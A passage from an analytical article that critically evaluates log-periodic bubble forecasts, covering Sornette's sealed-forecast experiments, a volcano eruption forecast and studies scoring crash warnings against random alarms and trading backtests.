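4. It computed the document's digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and posted the string in a public archive that records the date.
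5. About six months later, on a day announced in advance, it published the document, so that anyone could recompute the fingerprint.

For most assets the document gave two date windows, one containing the central 90% of the fitted dates and the other the central 60%. The group interpreted these percentages as the probabilities that the bubble would end inside each window.

The fingerprints prevent the group from rewriting a forecast or hiding a bad one, but they do not provide a way to score forecasts. When the experiment began, the group left the definition of success for later work, though it admitted that stating one in advance would have been better.

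### Round one: four assets

The group sealed three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and a fourth on 23 December, and opened them on 3 May 2010. The last column gives its own verdict:

| Asset | 60% window | 90% window | Group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibovespa, Brazil's main share index | 27 Oct – 29 Nov 2009 | 19 Oct – 17 Dec 2009 | change of regime inside the window |
| Merrill Lynch index of euro corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 – 16 Jan 2010 | 11 Oct 2009 – 9 Feb 2010 | bubble had ended one to two months before the forecast |
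| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 – 25 Feb 2010 | 13 Oct 2009 – 7 Sep 2010 | change of regime inside the window |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 – 16 Mar 2010 | 5 Dec 2009 – 9 Apr 2010 | partial success or failure, bubble still growing |

A change of regime can be much milder than a crash. For the bond index, it was a slowdown in growth from 20% to 9.1% a year. The group used three measures, which sometimes gave different results: the largest fall after the forecast, the share of days on which the price rose, and a smoothed growth rate. Ibovespa counts as a hit because the share of rising days peaked and the growth rate dropped inside the window, although its largest fall came about two weeks after the 90% window closed. Cotton's largest fall began inside the window, but the price recovered and the growth rate showed no change. Only gold is a hit on all three measures.

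The size of the windows makes even the clear hits less impressive. Suppose the largest fall between the last price in the forecast and 27 April 2010, where the group's scoring data end, could have begun on any day with equal probability. The last column then gives the chance that it would begin inside the 90% window:

| Asset | Largest fall | Began inside the 90% window? | Chance for a random date |
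|---|---|---|---|
| Ibovespa | 11% in 30 days | no | 27% |
| Euro corporate bonds | 0.7% in 13 days | too small to judge | 58% |
| Gold | 13% in 68 days | yes | 100% |
| Cotton | 12% in 32 days | yes | 86% |

For the three assets with a real fall, the forecasts had two hits, compared with an average of 2.1 expected by chance alone. The gold window could not be scored as a miss, because it ran past the end of the scoring period. It also ran more than ten months beyond the last price, although the group's stated method used only fitted dates within six months.

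The falls were ordinary in size. For a random walk with no trend and a volatility of 20% a year, the largest fall over six months averages about 18%. The group noted that cotton's fall was comparable to others in the previous year.

Gold's change of regime did not last either. The price set a new record in May 2010, days after the group published its verdict. By then the group was again treating gold as a bubble, since its second round, which used data to 12 May, includes gold measured in Swiss francs.

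The failed forecast for corporate bonds could have been a warning about selecting fits. Only 11 of the 619 windows fitted to the bond index passed the group's filters, compared with 69 of 212 for Ibovespa and 118 of 417 for gold. In May 2010 the group introduced a "bubble index" that would have excluded the bond forecast, but it developed this index after seeing the results of all four forecasts, so the exclusion is in-sample.

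ETH Zurich (2010) announced the results more confidently than the group had in its analysis. The press article, also called *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, stated that all four assets had shown a clear regime shift, although the group had called the signals for cotton ambiguous. Silvio Borner, an economist at the University of Basel, told Swissinfo that Sornette may have gone too far in interpreting the results. Borner said the crucial question was when the shift takes place, because an investor who bets against a bubble at the wrong time can lose everything. Sornette thought that once someone can diagnose a bubble, predicting its end might be secondary. That may be true for a regulator, but diagnosing a bubble is a much weaker claim than forecasting the date it will end.

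### Round two: seven assets

In the second volume, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) identified seven bubbles and gave date windows for four of them. They posted the fingerprint at the end of May 2010 and revealed the names on 1 November:

| Asset | 60% window, 2010 | 90% window, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium, in Swiss francs | 5 Jun – 5 Jul | 16 May – 22 Jul |
| Platinum, in Swiss francs | 2 Jun – 4 Aug | 23 May – 16 Sep |
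| Nasdaq index | 5 Jul – 12 Aug | 28 May – 19 Aug |
| FTSE EPRA US, an index of property shares | 18 May – 16 Jul | 13 May – 22 Aug |

The scoring is in a separate analysis on the group's website, not in the volume. For the Nasdaq, the result depends heavily on the measure used. The index had already peaked in late April, before the group's data ended, and it reached its summer low in early July, just before the 60% window opened. A test that requires a peak would count the forecast as a miss. A test that requires any marked change of direction might accept the low, at least for the 90% window, although someone expecting a bubble to end would prepare for a fall, not a rebound.

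### Round three: 27 assets

The last round of the three is large enough to tabulate. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles, using data up to 10 November 2010, and gave date windows for 25. When they opened the forecasts on 2 May 2011, they scored each one as 1 (best), 0 or −1 (worst), and described the scores as "somewhat subjective". The diagnosis of a bubble received a 1 for 24 of the 27 assets and a 0 for the other three. The dates did less well. They also marked every asset that had a major correction within three days of 10 November:

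| Score for the date | Assets | Of these, corrected around 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | at least 13 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 |

The table leaves out copper and sugar, which also corrected around 10 November.

Fifteen hits out of 23 looks far better than chance. The average 90% window covered 44 of the 173 days between the last price and the disclosure, so a random date would fall inside it about a quarter of the time, which would give about six hits.

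The 15 hits are not 15 separate successes, because markets around the world fell together in the days around 10 November. Woodard and colleagues deserve credit for marking the affected assets. But their windows start close to the last price, so 24 of the 25 were open on 13 November, and a single worldwide correction then could turn nearly all of them into hits. If one common correction had come on a random one of the 173 days, it would have fallen inside 15 or more of the windows about a fifth of the time. The forecasters may have had some skill, since the correction did come early, but the evidence for it is closer to one correct forecast with a one-in-five chance of being right by luck than to 15 independent hits.

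The scoring was also generous, because five of the hits were cases where the correction came before the 60% window opened. One of these was the FTSE 100, the main index of London shares. During its 60% window, from 27 November to 26 December, the index rose above 6,000 points for the first time since 2008.

The cotton forecast shows how a hit can mislead an investor. Its 60% window covered just 12 and 13 November, and the price fell sharply around then from about $1.50 a pound, but three months later it passed $2. The forecast deserves its score of 1 as a prediction of a correction, but not as a prediction of the end of a bubble, which the experiment set out to date.

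The clearest hit outside the November correction is F5 Networks, a US technology company. Its shares fell about 21% in one day in January 2011, inside both windows, after the company gave a weak sales forecast. But the 90% window covered 73% of the period, and the sales forecast that triggered the fall would normally count as an outside shock under the model.

The group published 33 date windows over the three rounds. It kept its promise to reveal every forecast, which few crash forecasters have done, but it did not establish whether the windows beat chance. In the first volume it wrote that the margin over chance remained to be quantified, and in the third it still described the necessary statistical tests as something to develop. Such a test would need a definition of success fixed in advance and a comparison with assets that had risen just as fast but lacked the log-periodic pattern.

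### A volcano under the Pacific

Sornette and several earth scientists are now repeating the sealed-forecast procedure on Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 500 km off the coast of Oregon that erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2026), in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, use real-time data from instruments on the sea floor. They fit the same log-periodic formula to the rise of the sea floor and to the energy released by small earthquakes, and take tc as the time of the next eruption. Between 8 November 2025 and 8 November 2026 the team posted fingerprints of twelve forecasts. It intends to publish them all after the volcano erupts, or at a later, unspecified date if they prove wrong. As of 10 November 2026 the volcano had not erupted again and all twelve forecasts remained sealed. Observers can agree on the date of an eruption, unlike the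 end of a bubble. But all twelve forecasts concern the same eruption, and Lei and colleagues plan to define a successful forecast only after opening the documents.

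## How do the warnings score across many bubbles?

Anyone can run the log-periodic model over a century of share prices and count how often its warnings came before a crash, whereas Lei and colleagues have to wait for a single volcano. The count is fair only if the analyst defines a crash before looking at the results, includes windows from calm years, and compares the model's hits with those of random alarms.

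### How to score a warning

The number of crashes to predict depends on how a crash is defined. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (Yan, Woodard and Sornette, 2010) counts eight crashes of the Hang Seng index before 2000, defining a crash as a fall of more than 15% in less than three weeks. Brée and Joseph's 25% rule in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* gives nine.

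Analysts can also shorten the list afterwards by attributing undetected crashes to outside causes. Shu and colleagues consider outside causes the likely explanation for the crashes that went undetected. Chang and Feigenbaum mention that Johansen sees a nearly one-to-one match between log-periodic patterns and crashes without a clear external cause. This match is stronger evidence if the analyst classifies the causes before fitting the curves.

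Once the list of crashes is fixed, we can score the warnings with an error diagram, which plots the share of time under alarm on the horizontal axis and the share of crashes missed on the vertical axis. A method that raises alarms 20% of the time and catches 60% of crashes misses 40%. Random alarms covering 20% of the time would catch about 20% of crashes and miss 80%. All random methods lie on the straight line from "no alarms, every crash missed" to "constant alarm, no crash missed", and a method with some skill lies below it. Lowering the alarm threshold moves a method to the right and usually down.

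Because crashes are rare, a method can do well on this diagram and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 weeks fall in the year before a crash. A method that raises alarms in 200 weeks and catches 30 of those 50 has the same position as before, with 20% of all weeks under alarm and 40% of the pre-crash weeks missed. But 170 of its 200 alarms are false, and an investor who sells at each alarm needs to know that too.

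The diagram tests the claim that a bubble is present and a crash is near, but not whether the fitted date is right. To test the date, the analyst has to measure how many days it is from the actual end of the bubble and check whether a simple guess would have come closer.

### How close are the dates?

In *The timing of the popping* (2016), Gustavsson, Levén and Sjögren fitted the model to a selection of historical bubbles. They report accurate end dates in most cases, but say the dates depend a good deal on when the analyst makes the forecast. They also write that earlier studies had presented only successes, but Brée and Joseph had published misses in 2013.

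Gustavsson and co-authors propose reading tc instead as the start of a period in which prices are especially sensitive to bad news. A crash two months after tc, which counts against the fit in the economic derivation, would then count in its favour. Unless the forecaster also says how long the sensitive period lasts, almost any later crash will confirm the date.

The Hang Seng fits of Brée and Joseph show why the day of the forecast matters. Their data end on the day of the peak. For six of the 11 crashes, the best fit to the index puts tc one to three days later. For the other five, it puts tc 31, 34, 51, 52 and 290 days later. A forecaster who answered "tomorrow" every time would have been one day off in all 11 cases. A fair test would fit the model on days chosen without reference to the peak, such as the first trading day of every month.

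Liberatore's four historical fits are a little closer to that standard, because the data end 24 to 71 trading days before each bubble did. The fitted dates were off by 113 trading days on average. Guessing 50 trading days after the end of the data each time would have been off by only 19, and any fixed guess up to 150 days would have beaten the fits. The 1929 fit causes most of this gap, but without it the fits were still off by 45 days on average, compared with 17 for the 50-day guess.

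In *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator*, Shu and Zhu give ranges of dates for two bubbles in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. Their central 60% range for the 2007 bubble runs from 21 September to 22 October, and the index peaked on 16 October. For the 2015 bubble, the range runs from 10 June to 22 July, and the index peaked on 12 June. Both ranges contain the peak, but the last windows they used ended five days before it in 2007 and one day before in 2015. They give no range for the 2009 bubble, although their indicator detected it.

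Only v. Bothmer and Meister tested the date in both calm and turbulent years, using 750-trading-day windows of the Dow Jones, with a new window about every week. When they raised an alarm at every fit whose tc lay within the next year, a crash followed within that year 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random alarms. By this test, a fitted date in the near future was very little help in predicting a crash.

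### Who tested the warnings, and how

Most of the other evidence concerns warnings without a date. Yan and colleagues look for rebounds after falling markets. Shu and Zhu, and Shu and colleagues in their study of the 2020 crash, use the confidence indicator, the share of fitting windows that pass a set of filters. Two further studies trade on the fits. Cao, Shao and colleagues do so in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, and so does Bik (2018), in *Applying an Active Trading Strategy to Financial Bubbles*, a master's thesis. Their designs differ in ways that matter more than their headline results:

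| Study | Market and test period | Rules fixed without the test data? | False alarms counted? | Trading tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v. Bothmer and Meister | Dow Jones, 1912–2000 | no | yes | no |
| Yan and colleagues | S&P 500 rebounds, 1975–2009 | yes | only as time under alarm | no |
| Shu and Zhu | CSI 300, 2005–2018 | no | no | no |
| Shu and colleagues | four US indices, 2019–2020 | filters yes, signal level no | no | no |
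| Cao and colleagues | US property shares, 2023–2024 | partly | only through returns | yes |
| Bik | three share indices and Bitcoin | no | only through returns | yes |

### Alarms on the Dow Jones, 1912 to 2000

For v. Bothmer and Meister's alarms, it is possible to calculate both coordinates of the error diagram. Of their 4,761 windows, 229 ended within a year before a crash. The table scores their two filters:

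| | Non-negative crash risk | The same, with ω between 7 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 372 | 120 |
| Correct alarms | 96 | 65 |
| False alarms | 276 | 55 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 26% | 54% |
| Share of windows under alarm | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Share of the 229 pre-crash windows missed | 58% | 72% |
| Share that random alarms would miss | 92% | 97% |

Later authors quote different figures for this result, but both come from the same 65 correct alarms. Chang and Feigenbaum give a 54% chance of a crash within a year, because 65 of the 120 alarms were correct. Brée and Joseph write that the method flagged only a quarter of the windows that came before a crash (65 of 229, or 28%), and they conclude that requiring a non-negative crash risk led to poor predictions.

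Brée and Joseph's conclusion is too harsh. The condition on crash risk alone caught 42% of the pre-crash windows, and the share fell to 28% only when v. Bothmer and Meister added the limits on ω. A warning system also needs only one timely alarm before a crash, not one in every week of the preceding year.

Chang and Feigenbaum call searches of this kind perhaps the most convincing evidence that log-periodic patterns and crashes go together. However, the 65 correct alarms came in bunches before just two of the four crashes. How often random alarms would do as well depends on how much of the 88 years the alarms covered. If each alarm covers a year, the 55 false alarms would cover about two years if they came in one bunch, and up to 55 years if none overlapped. Random alarms would have a 5% chance of catching at least two of the four crashes if they covered 10% of the period, and an 18% chance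 if they covered 20%.

A similar search suggests that the range for ω would not carry over to other data. Chang and Feigenbaum describe how Sornette and Zhou also fitted every window of a given length. In the windows that ended in crashes, ω averaged 6.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6, significantly different from the other windows. If those values follow a normal distribution, nearly two-thirds of them lie below 7, where v. Bothmer and Meister's rule gives no warning.

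### Rebounds in the S&P 500

Yan and colleagues have the cleanest separation between learning and testing. They study "negative bubbles", in which the price falls faster and faster, and they use the log-periodic formula with a positive B. The end of a negative bubble is a rebound instead of a crash. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Define a rebound as a day on which the S&P 500 closes at its lowest level within 200 days on either side.
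2. Fit the formula to 11,662 windows between 1950 and 2009, each 110 to 1,500 days long.
3. Take the fits from before 1975 and sort them into those whose tc fell near a rebound and those whose tc did not.
4. Find parameter values that are common in one group and rare in the other.
5. For each later day, collect the fits whose tc lies near that day, and calculate the share of their telling features that belong to the rebound group.
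6. Raise an alarm when this share passes a threshold, and keep it on for 40 more days.

Varying the threshold gives a curve on the error diagram. For the years after 1975, the share of missed rebounds drops quickly as the time under alarm grows from zero, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign of "very significant predictive ability". They show curves for several ways of choosing the features but do not give counts of rebounds or false alarms. Step 5, as they describe it, could also include windows that end shortly after the day in question, and a live forecaster would not have those later data.

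The larger problem is that the warnings are compared with random alarms. By the definition in step 1, a rebound can only happen on a day when the index is at a 200-day low, so an alarm on every such day would catch all rebounds without any curve fitting. For a random walk with no trend, this alarm would be on for about 4% to 5% of trading days. If each alarm lasted 40 more days, as the paper's do, the alarms would cover no more than about 30% of the time. Both figures would be lower in a rising market.

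A 200-day low gives no advance notice of the bottom, but the scoring counts a rebound on the first day of an alarm as predicted. The curves show that the method beats random alarms. It would also have to beat the alarm based on low prices to show that the log-periodic fits contribute something. Even then, the result would concern rebounds, and whether it carries over to crashes is unknown.

### The confidence indicator in China

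Shu and Zhu calculated the confidence indicator on every fifth trading day from March 2005 to April 2018. With 141 windows for each of the 638 days, that made almost 90,000 fits. The signals for rising prices came in clusters:

| Signals | Highest value | What the index did next |
|---|---|---|
| January to October 2007 | 27% | lost over 70% in a year from 16 October 2007 |
| March to August 2009 | 10% | lost over 25% in August 2009 |
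| November 2014 to January 2015 | not given | the first signs of the 2015 bubble |
| April to June 2015 | 11.8% | lost 42% from 12 June to 26 August 2015 |
| October to November 2016 | not given | left unscored |
| September 2017 | not given | left unscored |

Shu and Zhu call this performance "outstanding", which seems justified at first. The clusters cover at most about 14% of the period and include all three major peaks. Random alarms with the same coverage would include all three about 0.3% of the time.

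This calculation wrongly assumes that the rules are independent of the events. Shu and Zhu took their filters from studies of "previous bubbles" by Jiang and colleagues, who examined the Chinese bubbles of 2007 and 2009, and by Sornette, Demos and colleagues, who examined the one of 2015. The three bubbles that the indicator found had therefore helped to shape its filters.

The last two clusters would have been the real test. Shu and Zhu comment that a bubble may be emerging and that a significant change may follow. Their data continue for well over a year after the 2016 signal and show no crash in that time. The index lost about a quarter of its value during 2018, so a generous scorer might count the September 2017 signal as correct. Without a time limit set beforehand, that judgment is subjective.

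Signals can also come very early. The index more than doubled between the first signals in January 2007 and its peak in October. The signals for falling prices were early too. One cluster began in April 2008, but the index kept falling until November. Anyone who bought at the start of that cluster would have lost more than half their money by then.

### The confidence indicator in 2020

Shu and colleagues ran the indicator on four US indices from January 2019 to December 2020. For the Wilshire 5000, the signals fell into four clusters: mid-December 2019 to late January 2020, 11 February to 4 March 2020, 10 August to 4 September 2020, and 23 November to 15 December 2020. The highest value, 11.2%, came on 20 February 2020, one day after the index peaked. Shu and colleagues treat the crash that followed as confirmation of the forecast.

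They do not score the other signals. If a crash is defined as a fall of 25% within 60 weekdays, the two clusters around the turn of the year preceded the same crash, and the two later clusters were false alarms. US shares fell by about 10% in September 2020 and rose for another year after the November and December signals. The clusters cover about 16% of the two years, so catching one crash is weak evidence of skill.

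The two studies also used different limits for accepting a fit. For the CSI 300, a fit had to stay within 15% of the actual price throughout. For the US indices the limit was 20%, so more fits could pass, which makes the values hard to compare.

Shu and colleagues conclude that the 2020 crash came from within the market and that COVID-19 only triggered it. They argue that the model detects only bubbles that grow from within, and that it had detected one. This argument assumes the model is reliable, so the same crash cannot also be evidence of its reliability.

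### Trading on the fits

Bik tested six strategies on the Shanghai Composite, the Euro Stoxx 50 and the S&P 500. The strategies hold the index and sell it when a model predicts that a bubble is about to end. They were profitable overall, and the best one sold at the tc from an ordinary least-squares fit. On Bitcoin, the strategies earned less than holding the currency, because the price recovered after the falls that the models had predicted.

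All three indices had been through several known bubbles, and selling at some point before a large crash will often beat holding through it, whatever prompts the sale. Bik also traded on a different signal, the generalised Hurst exponent, which measures how strongly price movements persist, and found it profitable overall too. That makes it harder to credit the log-periodic formula in particular. Choosing the best of six strategies using the same data that ranked them also adds some hindsight. Bik notes that the fitted dates are accurate when the analyst chooses a suitable window, but a trader has to choose it without knowing the outcome.

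Cao and colleagues (2025) report much larger profits in the most recent test. Their neural network forecasts a bubble score one to five days ahead. The score combines how far a share's price lies above or below its log-periodic curve, how much the press writes about the share, and how favourable the coverage is. The strategy bets on a fall when the predicted score reaches 0.7 and buys when it reaches −0.7. The average return was 34.13% a year, compared with 16.64% for a simpler version without the network.

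The abstract describes a backtest from 2018 to 2024, but the network was tested only on property shares, from November 2023 to December 2024. Over about the same 14 months, the S&P 500 returned 27.22% a year. The strategy's median return was 21.49%, so it did worse than the index on at least half of the shares. Its average Sharpe ratio (the return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility) was 1.19, compared with 1.87 for the index. Spreading money over all the shares would probably have raised the strategy's ratio, but the study does not report that figure.

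Cao and colleagues present Anywhere Real Estate as an exceptional success. Its returns of up to 86% a year came from two or three trades. They also identified the best of the five forecast horizons for each share after seeing the results. If the average return of 34.13% uses those horizons, it overstates what an investor could have earned.

The study splits its data by date into training, tuning and test periods, which is sound practice, but its network learns to predict the study's own score. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual score, and a fair test would compare that with the simplest forecast, that the score stays the same. Neither the score nor the trading rule uses the fitted date tc, and the study did not count crashes. The trading profits could show at most that prices tend to return to a fitted curve, and they are no evidence that the bubble ends at tc.

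### Do the fits add anything to a steep price rise?

Log-periodic fits pass the filters only when prices have been rising quickly, and a steep rise is a warning sign even without the formula. A useful test therefore compares the fits with a rule based on the rise alone.

The Hang Seng data of Brée and Joseph allow a rough comparison between the fits and a simpler rule, that the index has more than doubled. By their count, the best fit was inside the accepted ranges for 7 of the 11 bubbles, while the index had more than doubled in 8, so the simpler rule catches one more crash. Both rules rely on start dates chosen with hindsight, and neither count includes false alarms, because Brée and Joseph looked only at bubbles that crashed. They considered it premature to ask whether the parameters can tell a bubble that will crash from one that will not.

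For the CSI 300, we can also check for false alarms. One simple rule turns an alarm on whenever the index is at least twice its lowest level of the previous 12 months. This alarm was on at the peaks of 2007, 2009 and 2015 and off throughout 2016 and 2017, when the confidence indicator gave its two unscored signals. The doubling rule benefits from hindsight too, since it suits three bubbles whose size is now known. But it does as well as 90,000 curve fits on the same three events, so those events are not evidence that the fits are worth computing.

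The strongest evidence for the model, that 54% of its alarms on the Dow Jones were correct, has the same gap. The 4.8% for random alarms is an average over all weeks since 1912, including those after long declines, when a crash by most definitions is unlikely. The chance of a crash after a steep rise could be much higher. If half of all steep rises ended in a crash within a year, alarms that are right 54% of the time would add almost nothing, but if only a tenth did, the log-periodic pattern would be a valuable additional predictor.

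v. Bothmer and Meister's method could supply the missing number. An analyst would sort the 4,761 windows by how far the index had risen, and then compare, among the steepest rises only, how often a crash followed when the fit passed the filters and when it did not. With four crashes in the sample, the answer would be rough, but the same procedure would work on dozens of national indices and hundreds of individual shares.
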